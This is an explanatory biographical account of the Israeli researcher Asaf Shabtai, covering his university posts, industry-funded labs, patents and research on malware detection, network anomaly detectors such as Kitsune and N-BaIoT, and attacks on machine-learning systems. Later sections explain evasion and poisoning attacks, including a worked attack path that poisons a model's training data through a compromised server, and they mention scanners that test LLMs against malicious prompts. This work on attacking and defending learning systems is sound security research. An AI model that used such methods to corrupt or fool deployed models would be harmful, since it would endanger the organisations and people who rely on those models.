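# Asaf Shabtai: career and research in cyber security and machine learning at Ben-Gurion University

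## Education, university posts and industry-funded laboratories

Asaf Shabtai is an Israeli computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU) in Beer-Sheva, southern Israel. Shabtai works on the overlap of cyber security and machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Shabtai's early papers, from the 2000s, use machine learning to detect attacks on computers and phones. In the late 2010s Shabtai turned to studying attacks on the learning systems themselves, and more recently to the security of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Shabtai did nearly all of this research in teams, and much of it with companies that funded laboratories on the BGU campus.

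Shabtai is a full professor at Ben-Gurion University (BGU) and heads a laboratory there. In August 2026 the university's staff page, *Asaf Shabtai*, listed him in the Institute for Software, Systems, and Security, part of the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science. His rank comes from a March 2026 version of the page, *Prof. Asaf Shabtai*.

The staff page lists Shabtai in an institute, while older documents list him in a department. The university probably reorganised its computing departments while their staff kept the same posts. Ben-Gurion University's research portal still lists him in the Department of Information Systems Engineering. Papers from 2018 and 2022 use a longer name, the Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, and the French national library's record, BnF's *Asaf Shabtai*, placed that department in the Faculty of Engineering Sciences in 2018.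 Shabtai's office is still in a building that bears the department's longer name.

### Degrees and posts

Shabtai received a doctorate in information systems engineering from Ben-Gurion University (BGU) in 2011, according to a short biography on the web page *IoT Security Research Lab*. The page belongs to a BGU group that studies the internet of things (IoT), meaning everyday devices with a network connection. The biography lists no earlier degree. By 2011, Shabtai had been publishing on computer security for five years.

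According to the biography, Shabtai was a senior lecturer, the Israeli rank that corresponds to assistant professor, and at the same time a senior researcher at the Telekom Innovation Laboratories, which the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom set up with the university. The page dates from 2019 or later, though the biography on it may be older. *N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana et al., 2018), a paper on detecting hijacked IoT devices, also lists Shabtai as an assistant professor.

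His later promotions are harder to date. A November 2021 press release calls him "Prof. Asaf Shabtai". *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes him in its author biographies as "a professor", which could mean associate or full. He therefore became a full professor at some point between 2018 and March 2026.

According to dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, Shabtai co-edited the 2018 and 2019 proceedings of the yearly ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security. dblp also lists one book, a 92-page survey from 2012 of ways to stop confidential data from leaking out of organisations, which Shabtai wrote with two BGU colleagues, Yuval Elovici and Lior Rokach.

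### The collaboration with Yuval Elovici

Elovici has been the most important colleague in Shabtai's career. Elovici directed the Telekom laboratories while Shabtai was a senior researcher there, and heads BGU's Cyber Security Research Center, which the university and the Israeli prime minister's cyber bureau opened in 2014. Elovici studied electrical and computer engineering at BGU, then earned a doctorate in information systems from Tel Aviv University.

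Shabtai and Elovici have published together for about two decades. Ben-Gurion University's list of Elovici's conference papers, *Conference Proceedings*, includes three from 2006 written with Shabtai and Yuval Shahar, all on detecting electronic threats from time-stamped data. It also includes a 2003 paper by Elovici, Y. Ben-Shimol and an "A. Shabtai" on how to charge for internet traffic packet by packet. If this is Asaf Shabtai, the partnership began outside security.

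Elovici co-authored 49 of the 89 journal articles that dblp lists for Shabtai up to May 2025, including all 14 published by the end of 2013 and 35 of the 75 that followed. Shabtai's other regular co-authors include Rami Puzis, Lior Rokach and Gilad Katz. Elovici is not a co-author on much of Shabtai's work on aircraft and industrial control systems.

### How company money reaches the research

The Telekom laboratories are the oldest of the company arrangements. According to the IoT laboratory's page, Elovici led the cooperation with Deutsche Telekom for 14 years, which would put its start in the mid-2000s. In Ben-Gurion University's *Professional Activities*, Elovici explains that Deutsche Telekom outlines strategic plans, and about 10 BGU faculty members carry out applied research based on them, together with roughly 80 graduate students and programmers. When he wrote, the research areas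 were big data, cyber security and Android security. He reports one patent application a month and about 60 accepted papers a year.

This is fairly direct evidence that the sponsor influenced the choice of problems, at least in broad terms. A telephone company has an obvious interest in phone security, and Android security became one of Shabtai's main subjects from 2009. *Google Android*, a 2010 review of the system's defences by Fledel, Shabtai and colleagues, lists the Deutsche Telekom laboratories as the affiliation of all four authors. Nothing in Elovici's description suggests that the company dictated particular questions or findings.

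In November 2021 the Japanese technology company Fujitsu signed a three-year research agreement with BGN Technologies, the company through which BGU licenses its inventions and contracts with industry. The agreement set up a centre in Beer-Sheva for the security of AI systems, with about 20 researchers. In their joint announcement (Fujitsu, 2021), Fujitsu and the university said that Elovici would head the centre and named only one other researcher, Shabtai.

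BGU and Fujitsu would both develop security technologies for AI-based systems. BGU would also do the research, verification and evaluation, while Fujitsu would work out the test scenarios and support the evaluation. One of the first projects was on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. The partners wanted to use it to detect new kinds of attack on drones and fraud in network communications, as well as faulty products.

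The sponsor's influence is harder to establish here. dblp lists a paper by Shabtai, Elovici and others on out-of-distribution detection from 2020 and another from the summer of 2021, both before the agreement. More followed under it, including one in 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The group therefore already had experience in the area of the centre's first project, which may be why Fujitsu chose BGU. But in the announcement Elovici spoke of enhancing an existing collaboration with Fujitsu, so the company could have influenced the earlier papers too.

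The three years ended in November 2024. The next month, Fujitsu announced a set of security tools built from AI agents, programs in which an LLM chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out. Fujitsu said that the agents include technology it developed jointly with BGU, and that the part of the package that protects generative AI came from the same collaboration.

That second credit very probably covers two tools that Fujitsu now offers for LLMs. Fujitsu's *Automating Security Operations with AI* describes a scanner that automatically tests an LLM for more than 3,500 vulnerabilities. Guardrails based on the scanner's results then apply rules to detect and reject malicious prompts. Fujitsu planned field trials with the AI company Cohere from December 2024. The product page links to the 2021 announcement of the Beer-Sheva centre. The credit goes to the university as a whole, so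 it doesn't show how much Shabtai contributed to either tool.

It is unclear whether Fujitsu and BGU formally renewed the agreement. Ben-Gurion University's *Welcome To Fujitsu Lab* was still online in July 2026 with its 2021 text, including the words "newly-established". The university's *CBG Research Centers*, a list of the company centres on campus, repeated that text in November 2026, but an old web page is weak evidence that a contract is still in force. A 2026 paper on detecting when an LLM breaks an organisation's rules is slightly better evidence. It is listed under *Asaf Shabtai* in the Association for Computational Linguistics' author directory, and both Elovici and Omer Hofman are among its authors. Hofman is also the first-named inventor on a patent application that Fujitsu owns. At the least, people from the Fujitsu work were still writing with Shabtai after the original term.

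### Other partners

NEC, another Japanese technology company, is connected to Shabtai mainly through shared papers and patents. Masaki Inokuchi, the first-named inventor on two NEC patents that also name Shabtai, has co-written papers with him since 2018. Several of their papers deal with attack graphs, which are diagrams of how an attacker could combine weaknesses step by step to reach a goal. One 2018 paper is about building a low-cost replica of an industrial control system so that engineers can test its security without touching the real plant. Another, from 2021, presents a way to turn written descriptions of software flaws into models of attack techniques. NEC researchers later worked with Shabtai on a study of the risks to machine-learning systems in commercial use.

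Members of BGU's IoT laboratory have taken part since January 2019 in CONCORDIA, a European cyber security network under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. The laboratory also works with the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where Elovici was research director of iTrust, a cyber security centre. Dominik Breitenbacher, who co-wrote *N-BaIoT*, was a research assistant at iTrust.

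Not every company centre at BGU involves Shabtai. Ben-David (2021), in *Japan’s Fujitsu taps Ben-Gurion University for new cybersecurity center*, lists Dell-EMC, PayPal and Lockheed Martin as partners of the university. Lenovo has a hardware security centre there. The newest agreement, with Boeing, runs for five years and is worth over $10 million, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Boeing and BGU Launch Aviation Cybersecurity Research Center in Israel* (2026). Elovici speaks for the researchers in that announcement, which does not mention Shabtai, even though Shabtai has published on the security of aircraft systems since 2017.

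### Patents and who owns them

Patents show who funded which research more clearly than papers do. The *Asaf Shabtai* page on Trea, a site that compiles patent records, lists 16 granted patents with Shabtai as an inventor. Nine of them belong to companies that BGU does not own.

| Owner, as Trea lists it | Granted patents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| BGU's technology transfer company | 5 | No. 11,068,593 (July 2021): finding anomalies in the position messages that aircraft broadcast |
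| NEC and NEC Corporation of America | 4 | No. 11,909,754 (February 2024): a security assessment system |
| Deutsche Telekom | 3 | No. 9,509,716 (November 2016): a "social network honeypot" |
| Verint Systems | 1 | No. 10,454,958 (October 2019): assessing people's awareness of cyber security |
| Intelici-Cyber Defense System | 1 | No. 12,041,064 (July 2024): classifying data objects |
| No organisation listed | 2 | No. 8,171,554 (May 2012): early detection of electronic threats |

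Work owned by companies also appeared in journals. The Deutsche Telekom patent applies honeypots to social networks. A honeypot is a decoy that draws attackers in so that defenders can watch them. Shabtai and colleagues published an article on social network honeypots in 2017, a few months after the company got its patent. Patents from one line of work can also have different owners. Verint holds the 2019 patent on security awareness, and BGU's company holds a 2023 patent with the same title.

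### Reading the publication record

On 3 May 2025 dblp listed 89 journal articles, 109 conference papers and 112 preprints under Shabtai's name. Their total of 310 overstates his output because many papers, including *N-BaIoT*, appear twice, first as a preprint and then in a journal or at a conference. The CSAuthors page *Asaf Shabtai* later listed at least 314 papers from 2006 to 2026, a count that also includes such duplicates.

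Papers in this field usually have several authors, often a mix of students, their supervisors and company researchers. Only two of Shabtai's dblp entries list him as the sole author, not counting two headings for conference sessions. One is a 2010 conference contribution on malware (malicious software) on mobile devices. The other is a 2016 preprint on anomaly detection, a technique that learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it.

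Shabtai published 14 journal articles up to the end of 2013 and is first author of 11 of them. Shabtai is first author of none of the 64 published from 2017 to May 2025. The later papers usually list students first and professors last. A typical example is the paper by Tayouri and colleagues, which lists a doctoral student, a master's student, Shabtai and then Puzis, a faculty member. This change looks like the ordinary move from doing experiments to supervising them.

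This is still only a pattern, and the order of names does not show who had the idea, wrote the code or ran the tests. Shabtai and Elovici swap the last two places from one paper to the next with no stated reason. The preprint of *N-BaIoT* lists Breitenbacher before Shabtai, while dblp's entry for the journal version reverses them. A result from one of these papers belongs to the whole team unless the paper states who did which part.

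## Detecting attacks with machine learning, 2006 to 2018

Antivirus programs in the 2000s relied mainly on signatures, which are strings of code that identify a known piece of malware. Signatures rarely raise false alarms, but a new virus doesn't have one yet. Much of Shabtai's research up to 2018 focused on detecting attacks that no one had seen before, first with patterns that experts wrote and later with models that learned from data.

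### Patterns over time

The earliest approach used a computer's behavior over hours or days to detect attacks. Shabtai, Shahar and Elovici (2006), in *Using the knowledge-based temporal-abstraction (KBTA) method for detection of electronic threats*, were concerned that terrorists might write their own malware to attack power plants or telephone companies. They proposed a program that records time-stamped data on a computer, such as the number of running processes and the installation of new software. Knowledge-based temporal abstraction, a method Shahar had developed in the 1990s and applied to clinical data, then turns these records into descriptions of longer periods. For example, it might reduce thousands of readings to a single description of five hours at night with many file transfers and nobody using the computer. This could be a sign of a Trojan, malware disguised as an ordinary program.

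Security experts define in advance the patterns typical of each class of threat, and the software looks for matches. It can catch a new worm that behaves like older ones, but it will miss a threat whose behaviour no expert has described. Ten years later, in *Anomaly Detection Using the Knowledge-based Temporal Abstraction Method*, Shabtai (2016) added a step that mines patterns from the data automatically, so that the method could detect anomalies.

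Deutsche Telekom, the sponsor of the Telekom laboratories, owns a US patent from this work, *Architecture for Identifying Electronic Threat Patterns* (2011). Shahar, Shabtai and colleagues are the inventors. The first application dates from January 2006, four months before the team presented its conference paper.

### Malware on computers and phones

For Windows malware, the team replaced the experts' patterns with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Shabtai, Moskovitch and colleagues wrote *Detecting unknown malicious code by applying classification techniques on OpCode patterns* (2012) to help antivirus companies, which received thousands of suspicious files a day.

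Their method treats a program like a text document. A disassembler translated the machine code into readable instructions. The team kept only the OpCode from each instruction, the part that specifies the operation, and dropped details such as memory addresses, which can differ between two versions of the same malware. They then counted short sequences of OpCodes, as a program that sorts documents by topic might count phrases. Sequences of two worked best. The collection contained 39,011 different pairs, and the best set-up used the 300 that appeared in the most files. Each file became a list of 300 numbers, one for each pair, calculated by dividing the pair's count by that of the file's most common pair.

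The team collected 7,688 malicious files from the website VX Heaven and 22,735 harmless ones from Windows XP computers on the BGU campus. The disassembler could not read files that were compressed or "packed", a common way to hide malicious code, which left 5,677 malicious and 20,416 harmless files. The team tried 1,152 combinations of settings and classifiers, and always tested each classifier on files it had not trained on.

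With the settings that worked best on average, the most accurate classifier was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It classified 95.1% of the files correctly. It detected 84.3% of the malware, missing about 890 malicious files, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless files, or about 410.

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with accuracy above 96%, a detection rate above 95% and a false positive rate of about 0.1. These can't all describe one test on this collection, because 78% of its files are harmless and wrongly flagging a tenth of them would limit accuracy to about 92%. The false positive rate may be a misprint.

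A more serious problem is that the malware came from one source and the harmless files from another, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in two Android malware detectors in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. When the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malware from Chinese ones, the better detector found 96.4% of the malware. When both came from Google's store, it found 84.6%. They did not examine the OpCode study, so the size of any such effect there is unknown.

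Shabtai's team tested two other ways laboratory scores can mislead. They varied the share of malware in the files, because real collections contain much less of it than many test sets. Classifiers that trained on a larger share of malware wrongly flagged more harmless files. The team also trained classifiers on files up to a given year between 2000 and 2007 and tested them on later ones. The classifiers did better when their training files were more recent, so an antivirus company would have to keep retraining them.

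Researchers had no Android malware to learn from. Shabtai and Elovici (2010) presented Andromaly, a system that continuously monitors a phone and uses machine learning to classify its behaviour as normal or abnormal. Without malware to detect, they tested whether it could tell games from tools. Shabtai, Kanonov and colleagues (2012), in *Andromaly*, then wrote four malicious apps themselves and concluded that the system was effective at detecting malware. Four apps by the detector's own developers are weak evidence about what criminals would write. The article became influential, with 605 citations in the Scopus database. The group also applied its older method to phones in *Intrusion detection for mobile devices using the knowledge-based, temporal abstraction method*, which uses measurements such as the number of text messages sent.

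In the same years Shabtai worked on data leaks, including those caused by insiders. His 2012 book with Elovici and Rokach surveys the field, and Ben-Gurion University's website lists several of the group's own conference papers on the problem. M-Score (2010) estimates how much damage a set of data could do if it leaked. A 2011 paper analyses communication within groups to prevent leaks by e-mail. HoneyGen, from the same year, automatically generates honeytokens, fake records that no one has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of one suggests misuse.

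### How an autoencoder detects anomalies

By 2018 the group was using neural networks trained only on harmless data. Two of its detectors from that year, Kitsune and N-BaIoT, are built from autoencoders.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layers are narrower than the input, so it has to compress the data and then rebuild it, which works only if it has learned the regularities in its training data. Suppose the number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that a camera sends always rises and falls with the total amount of data. The autoencoder can store one value for both measurements and still rebuild both accurately. If an attacker makes the camera send huge numbers of tiny packets, the measurements no longer fit this pattern, and the autoencoder rebuilds at least one of them badly.

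To measure the rebuilding error, a program takes the difference between each input and its rebuilt value, squares the differences and averages them. Kitsune also takes the square root of the average. A large error means that the input does not fit the patterns of the training data, but it does not identify the cause. Unusual but harmless activity can also produce a large error.

### Kitsune

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed a detector that could run on a cheap router and learn without labelled examples. Elovici and Shabtai were the other two authors. Kitsune handles each packet in four steps:

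1. It calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same sender and receiver. They cover the size, number and timing of packets, with 23 statistics for each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute.
2. It divides the statistics into groups that tend to rise and fall together. Kitsune works out these groups during training, and the user sets the maximum size of a group.
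3. It passes each group to its own small autoencoder, which produces a rebuilding error.
4. It passes all of these errors to a final autoencoder, whose own rebuilding error is the packet's anomaly score.

The final autoencoder learns how the small autoencoders' errors normally relate to each other. If two errors usually rise together and one rises alone, the score can be high even when neither error is unusual in itself. The simplest alarm threshold is the highest score Kitsune produced during training.

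Kitsune calculates its statistics without storing old packets. For each stream of values, such as packet sizes, it keeps only a weighted count *w*, a sum *LS* and a sum of squares *SS*. The mean is *LS*/*w*, and the variance is *SS*/*w* − (*LS*/*w*)². When a new packet arrives after a time *t*, Kitsune first multiplies the three stored numbers by 2^(−λ*t*), so older traffic gradually loses its influence. A larger λ speeds this up, and each of the five time windows has its own λ.

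The team recorded nine attacks. Eight were on a network of eight surveillance cameras, and included scans, floods of traffic, a hidden wiretap and the insertion of fake video. For the ninth, they infected a security camera with Mirai, a program that hijacks IoT devices, on a Wi-Fi network with nine such devices and three PCs. They generally trained each method on the first million packets of a recording and tested it on the rest. The Mirai recording has only 764,137 packets, so they trained on its first 52 minutes instead.

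Kitsune was more accurate overall than the two other methods that process traffic as it arrives. It also compared well with two methods that could go through the stored data repeatedly. On most recordings, it had a lower equal error rate than one of these, a Gaussian mixture model. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses attacks as often as it raises false alarms.

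The clearest gain was in speed. On one core of a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, a single autoencoder processed about 1,000 packets a second, while 35 small ones together processed about 5,400. Several small networks need less computation than one large one because the computation in a network grows roughly with the square of its number of inputs. Each camera sent around 200 to 350 packets a second, so eight cameras would have overwhelmed the single autoencoder but not the 35 small ones.

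Kitsune treats all traffic during training as harmless. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss an attacker who is already on the network, and they suggest running a signature-based system alongside it.

### N-BaIoT

N-BaIoT uses similar traffic statistics for the narrower task of spotting IoT devices that have joined a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. Meidan and colleagues collected real rather than simulated data by infecting nine commercial devices in an isolated laboratory: two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam. Kitsune's Wi-Fi network had the same mix, so they were probably the same devices. All nine ran BASHLITE, a common type of botnet malware, and seven also ran Mirai. The team used each botnet to launch five kinds of attack, mostly floods of traffic.

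Each device has its own autoencoder, which compresses the 115 statistics to about a quarter of that number and then rebuilds them. The team split each device's harmless traffic chronologically into three equal parts. They trained the autoencoder on the first part, used the second to set the alarm rule, and ran the final test on the third part and the attack traffic.

The alarm threshold is the mean rebuilding error on the second part plus one standard deviation. In early experiments, judging each packet separately by such a threshold wrongly flagged about 5–7% of harmless cases. The team therefore added a majority vote over a moving window of consecutive cases, choosing for each device the shortest window that gave no false alarms on the second part.

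For the Danmini doorbell, the autoencoder flags any case with an error above a threshold of 0.042. The system raises an alarm only if more than half (at least 42) of the last 82 cases are flagged. A much shorter window would have been enough if false flags were scattered at random, so they probably came in bursts, perhaps when someone restarted the doorbell or used it in an unusual way. The other devices needed windows of 20 to 65 cases.

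Meidan and colleagues compared the autoencoders with three standard methods of anomaly detection, which they tuned in the same way:

| Method | Attacks detected | Mean false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | All | 0.007 |
| One-class SVM | Nearly as many | 0.026 |
| Isolation forest | Fewer, and varied widely | 0.027 |
| Local outlier factor | Nearly as many | 0.086 |

The autoencoders took 174 milliseconds on average to detect an attack. Since two of the other methods caught nearly as many attacks, the autoencoders' main advantage was fewer false alarms. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.007 would produce 350 wrong decisions in 50,000 harmless cases, about as many cases as the team recorded for the doorbell. Many of the 350 would belong to the same alarm, because neighbouring windows overlap.

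The devices also varied around this average. Most had no false positives in the test, while the baby monitor had the most. It also had the most varied functions, including an intercom and several sensors, which may have made its normal behaviour harder to learn. Nine devices are too few to establish this, and the results may not apply to more complicated products.

N-BaIoT also needs clean training data, which the team obtained by recording each device immediately after installation. This fails if the device arrives infected. As a possible solution, they planned to test whether a model trained on one device would work on an identical device elsewhere. dblp lists a 2023 paper by Meidan, Shabtai and others on collaborative anomaly detection for smart homes, which may continue this idea.

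### Later tests of the 2018 results

In a 2022 USENIX Security Symposium paper, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a much simpler detector on the Mirai recording. Their detector only counts the packets in a ten-second window and labels them all malicious if the count is outside a normal range. It calculates this range from harmless traffic, extending from the lower quartile minus 1.5 times the interquartile range to the upper quartile plus the same amount.

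| Detector | AUC | Attack packets detected at a false positive rate of 0.001 | Detected with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack packet a higher score than a random harmless one. The simple detector did best because the attack was obvious. Traffic jumped when the attack began, after 74 minutes, and all harmless activity seemed to stop. In a real network, an attack would probably make up only a tiny part of the traffic.

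This is strong evidence that the Mirai test could not justify a system as complex as Kitsune. It doesn't show that Kitsune fails on the other eight attacks, or that counting packets would catch Mirai outside a laboratory, and Arp and colleagues claim neither. They found at least three common methodological problems in each of the 30 leading security papers they reviewed, so Kitsune was not unusual. They also surveyed the papers' authors but published the answers anonymously, so readers can't tell whether or how Kitsune's authors responded.

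The same objection probably applies to N-BaIoT. Six of its ten kinds of attack were floods, which a packet counter might also detect, and Meidan and colleagues did not compare their method with one. This is a guess, because Arp and colleagues did not test N-BaIoT.

Other researchers have found problems with Kitsune's data when training new models on it. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The classifier relied mostly on the time of each event. The dataset joins recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the classifier could tell from the time which session the traffic came from. Without the times, the score fell to 0.662. This casts doubt on other classifiers trained on the combined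 data with the times included, but not on the original test, in which Kitsune handled each recording separately and did not use the time of day as an input.

*Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) reports that the 115 statistics do not fully capture some attacks, such as one in which an attacker secretly redirects local traffic through their own machine. Shabtai's group had a separate tool for such attacks, Vesper, which analyses echoes on the network. Ben-Gurion University lists Vesper among its IoT laboratory's papers.

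Researchers still use Kitsune's statistics, sometimes without its autoencoders. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) uses 100 of these statistics, and no other part of Kitsune, to detect criminals copying a victim's data out of a network.

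## Attacks on machine-learning systems, 2018 to 2023

Kitsune and N-BaIoT learn what is normal from recorded traffic. An attacker who can tamper with the recording, or make later traffic look normal, could mislead them. Researchers call the study of such attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. For example, someone could slightly change the colours in a photo of a cat so that an image classifier labels it a dog, while people still see a cat. A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. If a shop's staff kept marking their own newsletters as "not spam", an e-mail filter that retrains on users' reports might start letting all the shop's advertising through.

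### A survey of attacks on security software

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021), by Rosenberg, Shabtai, Elovici and Rokach, reviewed attacks on malware detectors, spam filters, face recognition and other security software. The team posted a first version in 2020. They noted that most research in the field was about images, although few people have a reason to fool an image classifier, while malware developers have an obvious reason to fool an antivirus program.

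The survey sorts attacks by seven characteristics, of which these five matter most here:

| Characteristic | Categories |
|---|---|
| Stage | During training (such as poisoning) or during use (such as evasion) |
| Goal | Stealing private information, causing wrong results, or making the system unusable |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box: can only send inputs and see results. Grey-box: knows some details, such as which features the model uses. White-box: knows the model's design. Transparent-box: also knows the defences |
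| Access to training data | None, read, add or modify |
| Output | A list of altered measurements, or a working file, e-mail or network message |

Evasion is a search for the smallest change *r* to an input *x* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *f* is the model and *x* + *r* is still a valid input. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each number in the input. One simple method then moves every number by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

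An attacker who can't see inside the model can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. This property is called transferability, and its causes are still unclear.

Programs are harder to alter than images because *x* + *r* must be valid. Any change of pixel colours still gives a picture, but changing one command in a program can make it crash or do something else. Commands also have no obvious equivalent of a slightly different colour. For example, replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file is not a small change in any useful sense. A program may also behave differently depending on its input, so the alteration has to work in every case.

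However, an attacker can easily add a lot of text to the end of a program's file without affecting how it runs, and no user will notice. The size of a change is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. Rosenberg and colleagues found no numerical measure to replace it, so researchers had to rely on experts' opinions.

Many published attacks avoid the problem by altering only the measurements that a model receives. The survey describes such attacks as mostly hypothetical, because they produce nothing an attacker could use. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed attacks on network intrusion detectors and industrial systems produced real traffic or signals. A high success rate in the other studies is weak evidence of danger to a working network. Rosenberg's own 2018 attack on malware classifiers is stronger evidence, because it generated working programs with extra calls to the operating system.

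The survey found few defences designed for security software. Several attacks succeeded against defences that had worked well for images. One common defence, retraining a model on altered examples, mainly protects it against the kind of attack that produced those examples. The authors preferred defences that don't depend on a particular attack, including two from their own group. Rosenberg and others found that their method for malware classifiers, sequence squeezing, offered a better balance of protection and computation than four alternatives. Kravchik and Shabtai found that attackers on an industrial system could stay hidden from the pair's detectors only by doing much less damage than they otherwise could. In both cases the developers tested their own defence, and researchers in computer vision have often broken defences after learning how they worked.

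Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that attacks on real security products are possible but difficult. They cited a 2019 attack on the antivirus product Cylance. They advised companies to test their own models for weaknesses, as they already do with their networks.

The group later designed new attacks as well, many on cameras and other vision systems. dblp lists Shabtai as a co-author of *The Translucent Patch* (2021), on a physical attack against object detectors, and *Adversarial Mask* (2022), on face recognition. *Phantom Sponges* (2023) describes a denial-of-service attack on object detectors. Rosenberg and colleagues had predicted that attacks of this type, which make a model use far more computing power than normal, would spread from image recognition to security software. Two papers with Kravchik and Battista Biggio, from 2021 and 2022, are about poisoning the detectors that protect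 industrial control systems. Some later papers on defending object detectors, such as *X-Detect* (2024), share authors with the work at the Fujitsu centre.

### Attack graphs and the NEC risk study

A company that uses machine learning also needs to know which attacks to worry about most. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) tried to find a way to work this out in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. Their co-authors included Shabtai and Elovici, along with Inderjeet Singh and Satoru Momiyama of NEC.

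Researchers often train a model by hand, on one computer, with a fixed set of data. For their threat analysis, Bitton and colleagues instead described a commercial system, using Uber's and Google's systems as references. It collects live data, retrains its model automatically and spreads the work over many machines, which gives attackers more places to interfere. The team listed 15 components to protect, eight kinds of threat and 21 attack techniques.

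To compare the attacks, they developed a severity score modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for ordinary software flaws. Eight experts compared pairs of attributes on a nine-level scale, judging, for example, which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, reduces the number of comparisons by dividing the attributes into groups. Comparing 20 attributes directly would take 190 judgements, but with four groups of five, an expert makes only 46, ten within each group and six between the groups.

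An attack scores higher if it does more harm and lower if it demands more of the attacker. The scores range from 5.6 to 8.0:

| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the system | 6.9 |
| Poisoning with the help of a substitute model | 6.3–6.8 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the system | 5.6 |

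Poisoning scored low despite its potential harm because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. The eight experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the authors call strong, though agreement doesn't show that their opinions were right. Experts whose answers failed a consistency check had to revise them.

The score rates an attack in general, but the danger to a company also depends on its network. To account for this, the team used attack graphs, the step-by-step diagrams from Shabtai's earlier work with NEC. To open an office safe, for example, a burglar needs to get into the office *and* know the code. Getting into the office takes an unlocked window *or* a stolen key. An attack graph shows these conditions as points joined by arrows, so a defender can see which single fix would block the most routes.

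MulVAL, an open-source tool, builds such graphs automatically from facts about a network and rules about attacks. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can reach a program on it over the network and that program has a certain kind of flaw. MulVAL could not represent how changing a file of training data could change a model's decisions. Bitton and colleagues added facts about models, training data and retraining, and rules for attacks on them. The group later extended MulVAL to AI agents in a tool called ATAG.

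They demonstrated the extension on a simplified company network and found two ways to evade its model:

1. The attacker poses as a customer, sends the model many queries and uses the results to design an input that it misjudges.
2. The attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to reach the database of training data and poisons the data. The company retrains its model every hour, so the poisoned data soon takes effect.

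The risk of each path is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. If an attack needs several steps, the method multiplies their likelihoods. The customer path has one uncertain step, with a medium likelihood of 0.61, and an impact of 0.33 for tampering. Its risk is 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.20. The poisoning path has three uncertain steps and a higher impact, 0.66, because it could also make the model unusable. Its risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.10. The company should therefore block the customer path first.

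This ranking follows the paper's worked example, which conflicts with its general formula, probably because of a misprint in the formula. The formula assigns 0.71 to attacks with low performance and 0.35 to those with high performance, but the example uses 0.35 for a low-performance attack. The example makes more sense, since an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. With the formula as printed, the poisoning path would also have a risk of about 0.20, making the two paths practically equal.

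Even with the right numbers, a risk of 0.20 isn't a measured probability, because the likelihoods of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from CVSS categories rather than records of how often attacks succeed. Multiplying them also assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. The results are more useful for ranking problems than for predicting losses. Bitton and colleagues also point out that someone has to keep writing new rules for MulVAL as new attacks appear.

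### Attacks on tabular data

Banks and hospitals often use models that learn from tables, such as loan applications or patient records. An attacker can't change the entries in a table as freely as the pixels in an image. Someone who alters a patient's weight, for example, must also alter the body mass index, or the record will be inconsistent. Mathov, Shabtai and others developed an attack in 2022 designed to preserve such relationships.

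In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), Itzhakev, Giloni, Elovici and Shabtai compared seven evasion attacks and tested how easily a defender could spot them. They trained four models on each of three datasets, which held records of 4,971 Twitter users, 83,978 intensive-care patients and 54,825 video broadcasts. The models predicted whether a user was hateful, whether a patient would die and whether a broadcast had high resolution.

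Two of the attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, query the model repeatedly and adjust the record after each result. The other five use a substitute model and send the real one a single query. Four of these alter the features that matter most to a model's predictions, and one picks features at random. For entries that depend on others in complicated ways, such as some medical scores, the team trained separate models to predict a plausible new value.

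The team trained a separate anomaly detector on the normal records of each class to spot altered records. Suppose an attacker alters a loan application that a bank would have rejected, and the model now approves it. The application may still look normal among all applications or among rejected ones, but unusual among approved ones, so the detector compares it only with approved applications. The team tried this with autoencoders and with isolation forests, which flag records that are easy to separate from the rest.

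On the Twitter data, each type of attack had a different weakness:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Successful attacks that the isolation forest detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | About 300 | 100% |
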